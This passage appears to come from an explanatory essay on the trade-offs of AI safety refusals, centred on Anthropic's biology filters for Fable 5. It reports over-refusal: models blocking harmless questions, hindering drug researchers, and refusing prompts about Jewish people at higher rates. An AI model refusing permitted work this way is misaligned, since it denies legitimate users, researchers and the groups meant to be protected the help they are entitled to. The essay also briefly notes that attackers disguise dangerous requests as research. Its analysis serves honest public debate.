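The case for caution is that the worst outcomes would be severe and would mostly harm people who never used the model and had no say in how it was set. Anthropic judges that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere, and that skilled attackers know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. A user whose question goes to a weaker model loses only the difference in quality between the two answers. Anthropic adds that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed Fable 5 by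 weeks or months for everyone, including the great majority who had no use for its biology capabilities.

Suppose, for illustration, that each harmful answer has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000 people, an average of 0.1 deaths per answer. Blocking 1,332 harmless questions to prevent one such answer is then worthwhile unless answering them would have saved more than one life per 13,320 questions. That decision is easy for questions about film directors but not for questions from doctors and drug researchers, and nobody knows how many deaths harmful answers cause or how many lives harmless ones save well enough to settle it.

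The benefit of refusing also shrinks if an attacker can get the same help from another model. DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights anyone can download, refused about 1% of the clearly dangerous biology prompts. A filter on Fable 5 can prevent only the additional harm that Fable 5 makes possible. This is a reason to block requests that need abilities weaker models lack, such as advanced virology, and to allow ordinary questions about poisons, whose answers are in textbooks.

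Overcautious refusals mainly hurt people whose legitimate work is close to something dangerous. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. If a blocked question would have led to a treatment like that, the refusal also hurts patients, who have no more say in the decision than the victims of an attack would.

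Anthropic's remedy is to give approved users fewer restrictions. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) invites organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2 but without its strong safeguards in those fields. This could help a drug company or a hospital, but it does little for a retired chemist, a novelist or a historian of the hat trade, who don't belong to such an organisation and are more likely to ask unusual questions.

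Models can mistakenly refuse prompts about particular groups more often, which burdens the people this extra caution is meant to protect. In the audit of open models, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in a test about social groups, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, declined to reply to a user who wrote only that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish.

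For rare facts, the harm from a false refusal depends on the answer the model would otherwise have given. If a model like GPT-4o mini, which can't correctly answer most rare PopQA questions, refuses on safety grounds to answer a harmless question about an obscure general, the refusal usually replaces a wrong answer. Removing the refusal would help that user only if the model then gave the correct answer or indicated that it didn't have one.
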